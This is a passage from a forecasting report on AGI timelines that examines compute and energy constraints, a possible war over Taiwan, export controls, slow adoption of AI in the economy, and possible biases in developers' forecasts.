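Developers can get more out of the chips they have. Li estimates, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The remaining gain of almost 1.8 times presumably came from a mixture of better software and better-designed hardware. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

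If the world's total chip capacity stopped growing, a leading AI developer could still increase its own for some time by outbidding other users. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A chip shortage would therefore hurt ordinary users of AI before it stopped the companies closest to AGI.

### Electricity and permission to build

The world had about 36 gigawatts (GW) of hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expected 62 to 108 GW by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute's own panel of experts forecast 92 GW.

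Companies could afford to build more than the 92 GW that the experts forecast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, going from 36 GW to 92 GW would cost $2.8 trillion, or about $470 billion a year over six years. Four companies together already spend much more than that, although some of their spending replaces old equipment or has nothing to do with AI. The experts gave their forecasts in late 2025, before the companies raised their spending plans. But if 92 GW turns out to be right, electricity or construction will probably have been the limit.

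The price of electricity is rarely the obstacle. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $700 million at 8 cents each. If its equipment and buildings cost $50 billion and last five years, they add about $10 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 7%, so AI companies can outbid almost any other customer.

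Getting a grid connection is the harder problem. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA said that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually from gas. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year through gas plants, reopened nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

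The Stanford page gives much more pessimistic figures, with energy capacity growing by 15% a year and demand for compute by 310%. Energy can't have limited compute to 15% growth so far, because the computing capacity sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold, far more than chip efficiency improves in a year. But the problem could worsen as data centres go from using a small share of electricity to a large one.

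Neighbours can stop a data centre even if it has money, chips and a power supply. They object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025.

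That large total includes projects that started late as well as those that were abandoned, and a developer that loses one site can often find another. Local refusals therefore tend to slow projects rather than stop them. They would become much more serious if whole states or countries stopped issuing permits. Ordinary delays can matter too. Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

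### War over Taiwan

For years, Taiwan has made around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but TSMC manufactures them. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, an invasion could shut down most AI chip production even if no other country joined the fighting, because sanctions against China would stop it. A blockade might be enough, since Taiwan imports nearly all its energy.

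Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running. New chips would arrive for a few months, until the finished stock ran out, and then deliveries would almost stop. Most installed chips would work for several more years, because growth has been so fast that most of them are new. If capacity has been growing 2.5 times a year and every chip lasts exactly five years, 94% of it would still be working two years after deliveries stopped, and 84% after three. The share would fall to 60% after four years and zero after five.

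Factories outside Taiwan reduce the danger, but not by much yet. TSMC has produced advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and said in 2025 that the state would have about 30% of its most advanced capacity once its planned factories there were finished. The first of them took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production. In 2025, Nvidia's Arizona-made chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, though TSMC plans to do this in Arizona too. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but neither has matched TSMC's output of AI chips. The memory comes largely from South Korea, which a war in the region could also affect.

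When the world's AI capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the previous year's output makes up 60% of the total stock. If factories elsewhere could maintain a fifth of that output, capacity would grow by about 12% in the year after an invasion instead of 150%.

War over Taiwan is the most plausible single event that could hold compute roughly level for several years. It would not make AGI impossible, because other countries would rebuild the chip industry at great expense and researchers would keep looking for ways to use fewer chips. A nuclear war could prevent both.

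### Export controls and the Nvidia halts

Export controls deliberately create a shortage in one country. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In January 2026 it relaxed them for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, and then approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the latest quarter. It also reports that Beijing was restricting imports to make China less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had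 withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The H200 chips left in a warehouse in Hong Kong would add up to roughly a third of OpenAI's capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100. China's chip shortage is partly its own government's choice, and Chinese officials could reverse that part if they came to think AGI was close.

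A second halt followed within ten days, when Nvidia stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Cloud companies there could legally buy Nvidia servers and rent them to Chinese customers who faced restrictions on buying the chips directly. *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) reports that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would block their orders, and that nobody knew for how long.

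Chips also reach China illegally. The US has not approved Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for export to China, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they were in at least two data centres linked to Megaspeed, a company now on a US blacklist.

These measures make it more likely that an American company will build AGI first, but they do little to delay AGI, because the leading developers are American and can still buy chips. They might speed those companies up slightly, if Nvidia sells them the chips it can't sell in Asia. The controls have left Chinese developers at most a few months behind. The larger risk to AGI is that if China expects to be cut off from the best chips permanently, it has less to lose from a war that stops Taiwan from making them.

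### How war and rivalry could speed AI up

Governments at war have often pushed technology forward. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain developed radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb much faster than companies would have in peacetime. *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) lists geopolitical rivalry and competition between companies among the forces that speed up AI. The US Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, with about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, largely because it feared dependence on Taiwan and competition from China.

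However, state money would add less to AI than it did to nuclear physics. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. The capital spending of four technology companies in 2026 equals more than 2%. A government would have to spend an extraordinary amount to add much to that, though it could rescue a company such as OpenAI if private investors gave up.

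A government's legal powers may matter more than its money, because they act directly on shortages that money is slow to fix. A government can overrule a city council, give a data centre priority for a grid connection and order factories to make memory chips instead of other products. A US administration that believed it was in a race with China might use these powers even in peacetime.

The war on Iran gives this view a little support, since AI research sped up during the same year, but that war did not stop advanced chip production. A war over Taiwan would probably bring a large increase in state funding and a severe shortage of compute at the same time. The shortage would matter more for the first few years, because new chip factories take that long to build and money cannot buy chips that nobody is making. After that, the world might have more chip factories, in more countries, than it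 would have had in peacetime.

The prospect of AGI could also provoke a war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that if a country sees that a rival is about to build AGI, it may expect to lose its export markets and military strength, and may attack while it still can. The first sign of an attack may therefore come when AI companies seem closest to success.

### Pandemics and depressions

The Covid-19 pandemic did little to slow AI. OpenAI published GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown. The pandemic contributed to a shortage of chips, but it also increased demand for computing, and AI researchers can mostly work from home. A pandemic would have to be far deadlier to cause a long delay, for example by killing or disabling many of the people who run chip factories and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk from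 natural pandemics to fall and the risk from engineered ones to rise as biotechnology becomes easier to use.

A depression would hold back AGI mainly by reducing investment, as a loss of confidence in AI would, but the lost investment would be harder to replace. In an AI crash, a rich company from another industry could buy the chips, but in a depression that company would be short of money too, and governments would have many other claims on their budgets. However, electricity and construction would become easier to get. Firms desperate to cut costs might also adopt AI sooner, so AI revenue might not fall as far as the rest of the economy.

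### How long a shortage would delay AGI

The length of a delay depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms. Suppose developers' compute grows 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. That rate of algorithmic improvement is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. Multiplying the two gives progress of 7.5 times a year. The table shows how long developers would take to make what would otherwise be three years of progress.

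| What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 years |
| Developers lose half their compute once, then growth resumes | 3.3 years |
| Compute stops growing | 5.5 years |
| Compute stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 11 years |
| Compute stops growing and AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.8 years |

("Half as fast" means that algorithms take two years to achieve what they would have achieved in one.)

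A one-time loss of compute does little damage because normal growth soon replaces it, but a long halt in growth is much worse. A data centre fire or a bad year on the stock market belongs in the second row of the table, and the loss of Taiwan's chip factories belongs in one of the rows below it.

Which of those rows applies depends on whether research can continue without more compute. A chip shortage would limit experiments, which could slow progress in algorithms too. AI might supply the much larger amount of research labour that Cotra's formula requires when compute is fixed. But AI systems doing research also need chips, so during a shortage they would compete with customers and with their own experiments for the same machines.

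In the last row, the shortage would still delay progress by ten months compared with a world in which AI speeds up research to the same degree and compute keeps growing. In that world, the same progress would take about 1.9 years. This is a better comparison than today's pace, against which AI appears to make up for the shortage completely.

None of these cases permanently prevents AGI. A shortage doesn't erase what researchers have learned, and somebody can usually afford to start again eventually. The interruption could become more permanent if it gave opponents of AI time to pass restrictive laws, or if AI companies lost the money and political influence they use to resist such laws.

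Compute growth will probably slow by about 2030 even without a crash or a war. The four companies' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2024, and at that rate it would reach $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the present American economy. Epoch AI says that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a large acceleration in compute production would need dramatic economic changes. If spending levelled off, annual sales of computing capacity might still grow by about 50% a year because of better chips, compared with 150% now. A slowdown around 2030 would matter little to a forecast of AGI in 2028 but a great deal to a forecast of 2035, because developers would have to make most of the remaining progress with much slower growth in compute, unless AI had by then made the economy large enough to pay for more.

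## Why a capable system may still not do most work

This report defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Such a system would count as AGI even if nobody used it, so slow adoption cannot stop AGI from arriving. Adoption matters only for definitions that require deployment, such as transformative AGI and full automation of labour as Sarma and colleagues interpret it.

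### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" is a slightly confusing term, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects on the economy, but over decades, even if the models improve quickly.

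"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In legal work, for example, a developer trains a model that reads contracts well (invention), and a software company turns it into a product for checking them (innovation). A lawyer decides to use the product (adoption). Over the following years, law firms change how they train junior staff and bill clients (diffusion). Different things limit the speed of each step, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

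User numbers are a poor measure of diffusion. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But an obstacle to diffusion can disappear quickly. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

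Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They ask whether trials could be faster. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On this view, some of the delay is a choice, and governments could shorten it.

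### Obstacles between a model and a job

Reliability matters more when mistakes are expensive and the employer has to pay for them. Suppose a person handles an insurance claim for $50 and an AI does it for $1, but the AI makes one extra $100,000 mistake in every 1,000 claims. Those mistakes add an average of $100 per claim, so the person is cheaper. The AI becomes cheaper only when it makes fewer than about one extra mistake in every 2,000 claims. If AI becomes more reliable than people, liability starts to favor using it, and a hospital might have to explain in court why it didn't.

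A system can do well in tests and still fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to their essay, treats such tools as outdated 2010s technology that language models have surpassed. That is a fair point about the technology, but a hospital would still have to test a newer system on its own patients.

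Licensing keeps a qualified person in the job but doesn't set how many the job needs. A doctor who only has to approve an AI's decisions might be able to care for many more patients. Radiology has not followed this pattern so far. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. One hospital's staffing is weak evidence, but it fits the explanation that radiologists do more than read scans and that demand for scans can grow when reading them becomes easier.

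Firms also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that workers have to keep too much of a factory's workflow in their heads. It contrasts this with a warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado, where the company's technology chief could start work almost immediately at a terminal in an unfamiliar part of the building because the system gave him exact instructions. An AI could fit into that warehouse easily, but in the typical factory someone would first have to explain to it how things are done.

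Workers who expect AI to replace them may not want to explain how they do their jobs. Some can also resist openly. Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars AI from writing or rewriting scripts. Dockworkers at American ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024, partly over automation. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and a new company that starts with AI has no existing staff to object. Worker resistance therefore looks strongest where new competitors cannot easily enter, as in ports, schools and government offices.

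Physical work needs robots as well as intelligence, so transformative AGI requires them, although AGI defined only by cognitive work does not. The engineer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, argues in geohot (2026), *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, that intelligence often isn't what limits the speed of physical work. A chip takes three months to make, with people barely involved, and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat.

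Even with excellent robot software, a great many robots would still have to be built. If half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do physical work, and one robot working around the clock can replace three of them, replacing them all would take 600 million robots. If factories built robots as fast as they now build motor vehicles, about 90 million a year, this would take nearly seven years. The figure is only illustrative, and it leaves out the time needed to build the robot factories.

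### How American factories adopted electric motors

Economists often compare AI with the electrification of American factories, where the productivity gain arrived about 40 years after the first electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

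*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power in steps. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft ("group drive"). Finally they put a motor on each machine ("unit drive"), which did away with the shafts.

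Unit drive let owners redesign the factory. They could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

The table compares the spread of motors with the growth of output per hour worked. The shares of power combine Devine's totals with the motor capacity that Atack and Bateman list in *Power in manufacturing*.

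| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Between 1909 and 1919 the share of power from electric motors doubled, yet productivity grew more slowly than in any earlier decade in the table. Productivity growth didn't surge until the 1920s. An economist in 1915 who saw motors in factories everywhere could have wrongly concluded that electricity did little for productivity.

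Reorganisation is only part of the explanation. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) points out that replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, and that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Labour also became more expensive, which gave owners another reason to get more out of each worker. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

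Some of these causes don't apply to AI. An office can use AI without a new building, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast. The first electric motors did much the same job as the steam engines they replaced, often at no lower cost, so owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. But a system that could do an accountant's whole job at a tenth of the salary would save money immediately, even if the firm changed nothing else. So the case for a 40-year delay is much weaker for AGI than for today's AI, which usually does part of a job and leaves the firm to rearrange the rest.

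The gains from steam power took even longer to arrive. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) summarises, found that they came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity. AI could have the same problem if it transforms programming and customer service but hardly changes nursing or construction.

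### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Because a language model works in ordinary language, doctors can consult it as they would a colleague, without the hospital deciding to adopt it. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys probably asked about different things, and neither figure shows how often doctors followed the advice.

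The boldest users set the pace of AI adoption in some industries but not in others. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to one that uses it, but a court or a public hospital can fall far behind and stay open. Transformative AGI requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks, including those in courts and hospitals, so reaching that milestone depends heavily on the cautious users.

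A capable system could do much of the adoption work itself, such as writing software to connect it to a firm's old databases, interviewing staff about undocumented procedures and training people to use it. But it could not issue itself a licence or accept legal liability. AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this would help only once superintelligence exists, and it assumes officials would cooperate.

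The group's strongest argument is that AI research needs very little diffusion, because the companies that build AI are lightly regulated, know how to use it and can adopt a new model immediately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as claiming the opposite, that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely used. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of improvement, at least for well-specified tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but the 2026 restatement reports that experts rejected the research papers AI agents produced in its first tests.

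Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence about what a much better system would do. One reason, given in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, is that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. As in AI research, the tasks people still have to do limit how much a job can speed up, and they take a growing share of the cost. If AI takes over those tasks too, the limit disappears, so productivity could disappoint for years and then rise quickly.

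### How much work AI does now

Brookings distinguishes how many firms and workers use AI from how deeply it changes their work. The number using it has grown very fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023.

The second is harder to measure. An August 2024 survey, discussed by Narayanan and Kapoor and by their critics, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, though all these figures are now badly out of date.

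Spending gives a more recent, though rough, indication. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell nearly $100 billion of AI a year, less than 1% of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers pay their workers. AI is cheaper than labour, so its share of the work must be larger than its share of the cost. If AI cost a tenth as much as people for the same work, those sales would represent about $1 trillion of human work, or 7% of the American total. The true share would be lower, because many of the customers are in other countries and some use AI for fun. Even on generous assumptions, AI is far from doing most work, but Anthropic's 14-fold growth in revenue within a year suggests that this could change quickly.

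Experiments inside firms have found productivity gains from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The assistant used a much weaker model than today's, but customer support is a task that suits AI well.

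Estimates for whole economies differ much more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several estimates of how much AI adds to annual growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu estimates about 0.07 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how many tasks AI can do profitably and how soon firms will adopt it.

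If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, employment should show it. The 2026 studies find at most a narrow effect:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stanford (August 2026) | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France (October 2026) | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
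| Statistics Canada (November 2026) | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The Stanford study is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The French figures come from the bank's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, and Head Topics reported the Canadian figures in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. In 2025 the same Stanford researchers found a relative decline of 13%, so the gap seems to have widened.

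It is hard to show that AI caused the decline among young workers. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it, and high interest rates or a fall in technology hiring after the pandemic could have affected the same jobs. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found similar declines among young workers, but these were not strongly linked to whether the firm had adopted generative AI. The Canadian result also points to other causes. Still, employers can cut hiring long before they dismiss anyone, so an early effect of AI would most likely appear among young people.

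### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

Karger and colleagues asked people to separate AI's future capabilities from its effects on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked for forecasts of the American economy in each case.

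The rapid scenario goes beyond what this report calls AGI, because AI surpasses people at most physical tasks as well as most cognitive ones, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Robots can help in any home or factory, and AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. Respondents knew that regulation and other obstacles might still delay the use of such AI.

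| Economists' median forecast | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| White-collar share of the labour force, 2050 | 22% | 20% |

In 2025, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force. The median economist forecast that more than half would still be in it in 2050, even if machines had become better than people at most tasks two decades earlier. Evidently the median economist doesn't expect transformative AGI to follow soon after that capability. Economists most often explained their forecasts of modest growth by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, citing electrification, cars and personal computers.

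AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3% a year by the late 2040s. Economists were also much less sure of their forecasts for that scenario, with a median range of 1% to 7%.

The most important result from Karger and colleagues is that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, not about the pace of progress. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly accept the same economics and differ over how capable AI will become.

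For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other 30%. Their growth forecasts differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. If they instead agree that rapid progress is 20% likely, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, their forecasts differ by 1 percentage point.

Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for experience and location, which made little difference to most results. Respondents also gave rapid progress by 2030 a low probability (14% on average among economists), and they answered before METR reported on Anthropic. New evidence about AI research should raise that probability, but it would not show how quickly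 a hospital or a factory will change.

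## Whether developers' technical focus distorts their judgement

Some critics think AI developers, and the forecasters close to them, misjudge when AGI will arrive because they focus mainly on the technical side. Someone can know how to train an AI model without knowing how soon hospitals will use it or whether a parliament will ban it. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though several of the forecasts below use other definitions.

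### Klee's charge against the Future Fund

Trevor Klee made this criticism in a 2022 essay for the Future Fund's prize. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Klee objected that Beckstead "only cites technical considerations".

Beckstead believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do, that chips and algorithms would probably keep improving for decades, and that progress in deep learning was impressive. He also started from a general rule for estimating how soon people will reach a goal they have not reached yet, one version of which gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. His reasons why AGI might take until after 2100 were too little data or hardware, researchers who were not clever enough, stagnating technology, and difficulties he had not thought of. He did not mention law or public opposition.

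Beckstead's definition of AGI makes this omission more serious. He imagined computer programs that could do any job for $25 an hour or less, and would count AGI as developed once AI was transforming the world as profoundly as such programs would. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and schools could delay that transformation even if the programs worked perfectly.

Beckstead knew that regulators can matter. In a discussion with Klee about the essay, he compared his estimate to valuing Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion start-up. He would guess the size of the market, the chance that it could make electricity cheaply enough, and its odds of getting regulatory approval. He gave no such odds for AGI. Klee wanted the fund to pay 20 researchers to spend six months writing down everyone's assumptions, as climate scientists do. Beckstead doubted that this would give the forecast a solid basis, but it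 would probably have revealed that the odds for regulation were missing.

Klee compared forecasters like Beckstead to an executive at Westinghouse, a reactor maker, who called the film *The China Syndrome* a "character assassination of an entire industry" days before the Three Mile Island accident. In Klee's view, nuclear companies thought their only barriers were technological. But the executive's complaint to a newspaper shows that he was already worried about public opinion. Orders for reactors had also collapsed by then, so the industry's biggest misjudgement was probably about its market.

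Beckstead was a funder with a doctorate in philosophy, not a developer, so any technical focus he had did not come from building AI. He left the public's response out of his explanation, but that does not show that he overrated the technology, or that he would have predicted the response badly if he had tried.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | How it would distort forecasts | Evidence that would show it |
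|---|---|---|
| Attention to what one's training measures | Engineers extrapolate test scores and forget about voters and customers | Engineers and economists with the same information disagree, and engineers predict test scores much better than sales or laws |
| Selection of optimists | People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field | New recruits already give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who choose other careers |
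| Money and status | Early dates attract investors, staff and attention | Forecasts get earlier when a company is raising money, or are earlier in public than in private |
| Agreement within a closed community | Colleagues repeat each other's assumptions | Many forecasters make the same mistake at the same time |

Differences in who chooses to work in AI can distort a survey of the field, even if everyone reasons well and working in AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose half of all well-informed people expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60, for an average of 40. If those who expect it in 20 years are four times as likely to go into AI, they will make up 80% of the field, and a survey of AI researchers will give an average of 28 years, 12 fewer than a survey of all well-informed people.

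AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this effect in a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median among other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats two decades as a likely upper limit on the bias, because AGI researchers may also have known more. The sample included only 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 from other AI researchers. AI's progress since those predictions makes it more plausible that the AGI researchers knew more.

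Salvaggio (2025) likewise argues in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that students rarely train for a career they think is impossible. But the article reports a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. So selection had not filled AI research with believers in AGI, though its effect could be much stronger at companies whose stated goal is AGI. The survey does not fully support the article's title, since a researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect new methods to produce AGI soon.

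It is easy to argue that money distorts developers' judgement. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising. Its promises of a transformed civilisation are too distant and vague to check now, so they keep attracting attention and investment. The paper adds that venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise. Scientists can face similar pressure. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years. The European Union later chose a project he led for one of its largest research programmes, but nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019.

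However, many predictions about AGI have dates, including several that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. In 2011, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and his latest forecast for minimal AGI still centres on about the same year. Demis Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, and by October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. The paper describes an "ever-receding technological horizon", but these dates have stayed the same or moved earlier, and the public will soon be able to check them. The paper also doesn't compare company leaders with people who have no financial interest in AGI, so it cannot show that such interests caused the leaders' early dates.

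However, Anthropic's public account in August 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its research was more modest than its private one. That does not rule out a motive, because a company worried about regulation may want to sound modest.

Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

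*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average forecast is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number is still only about nine. These correlations are illustrative.

Companies can also influence the evidence that forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. Outside testers often measure much lower scores than developers report, so results from groups such as METR and ARC Prize deserve more weight. But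 complete independence is hard to find. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' own report, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry, because any company that fell behind the curve would lose to its competitors. A confident forecast of AGI may similarly attract the money and talent that make AGI possible. As an illustration, suppose the chance of AGI by some date is

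20% + ½ × the forecast that investors believe

Developers' forecasts can affect whether AGI is achieved. Suppose the chance of AGI becomes 30% if people believe a forecast of 20%, and 40% if they believe a forecast of 40%. The first forecast would be too low and the second exactly right. A frightening forecast could instead lower the chance by persuading governments to slow development. Developers are therefore harder to judge by their results, since a successful prediction may partly reflect how persuasive they were.

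### Predictions of what AI can do

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

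In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress was much faster than they expected. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it by even more.

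A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
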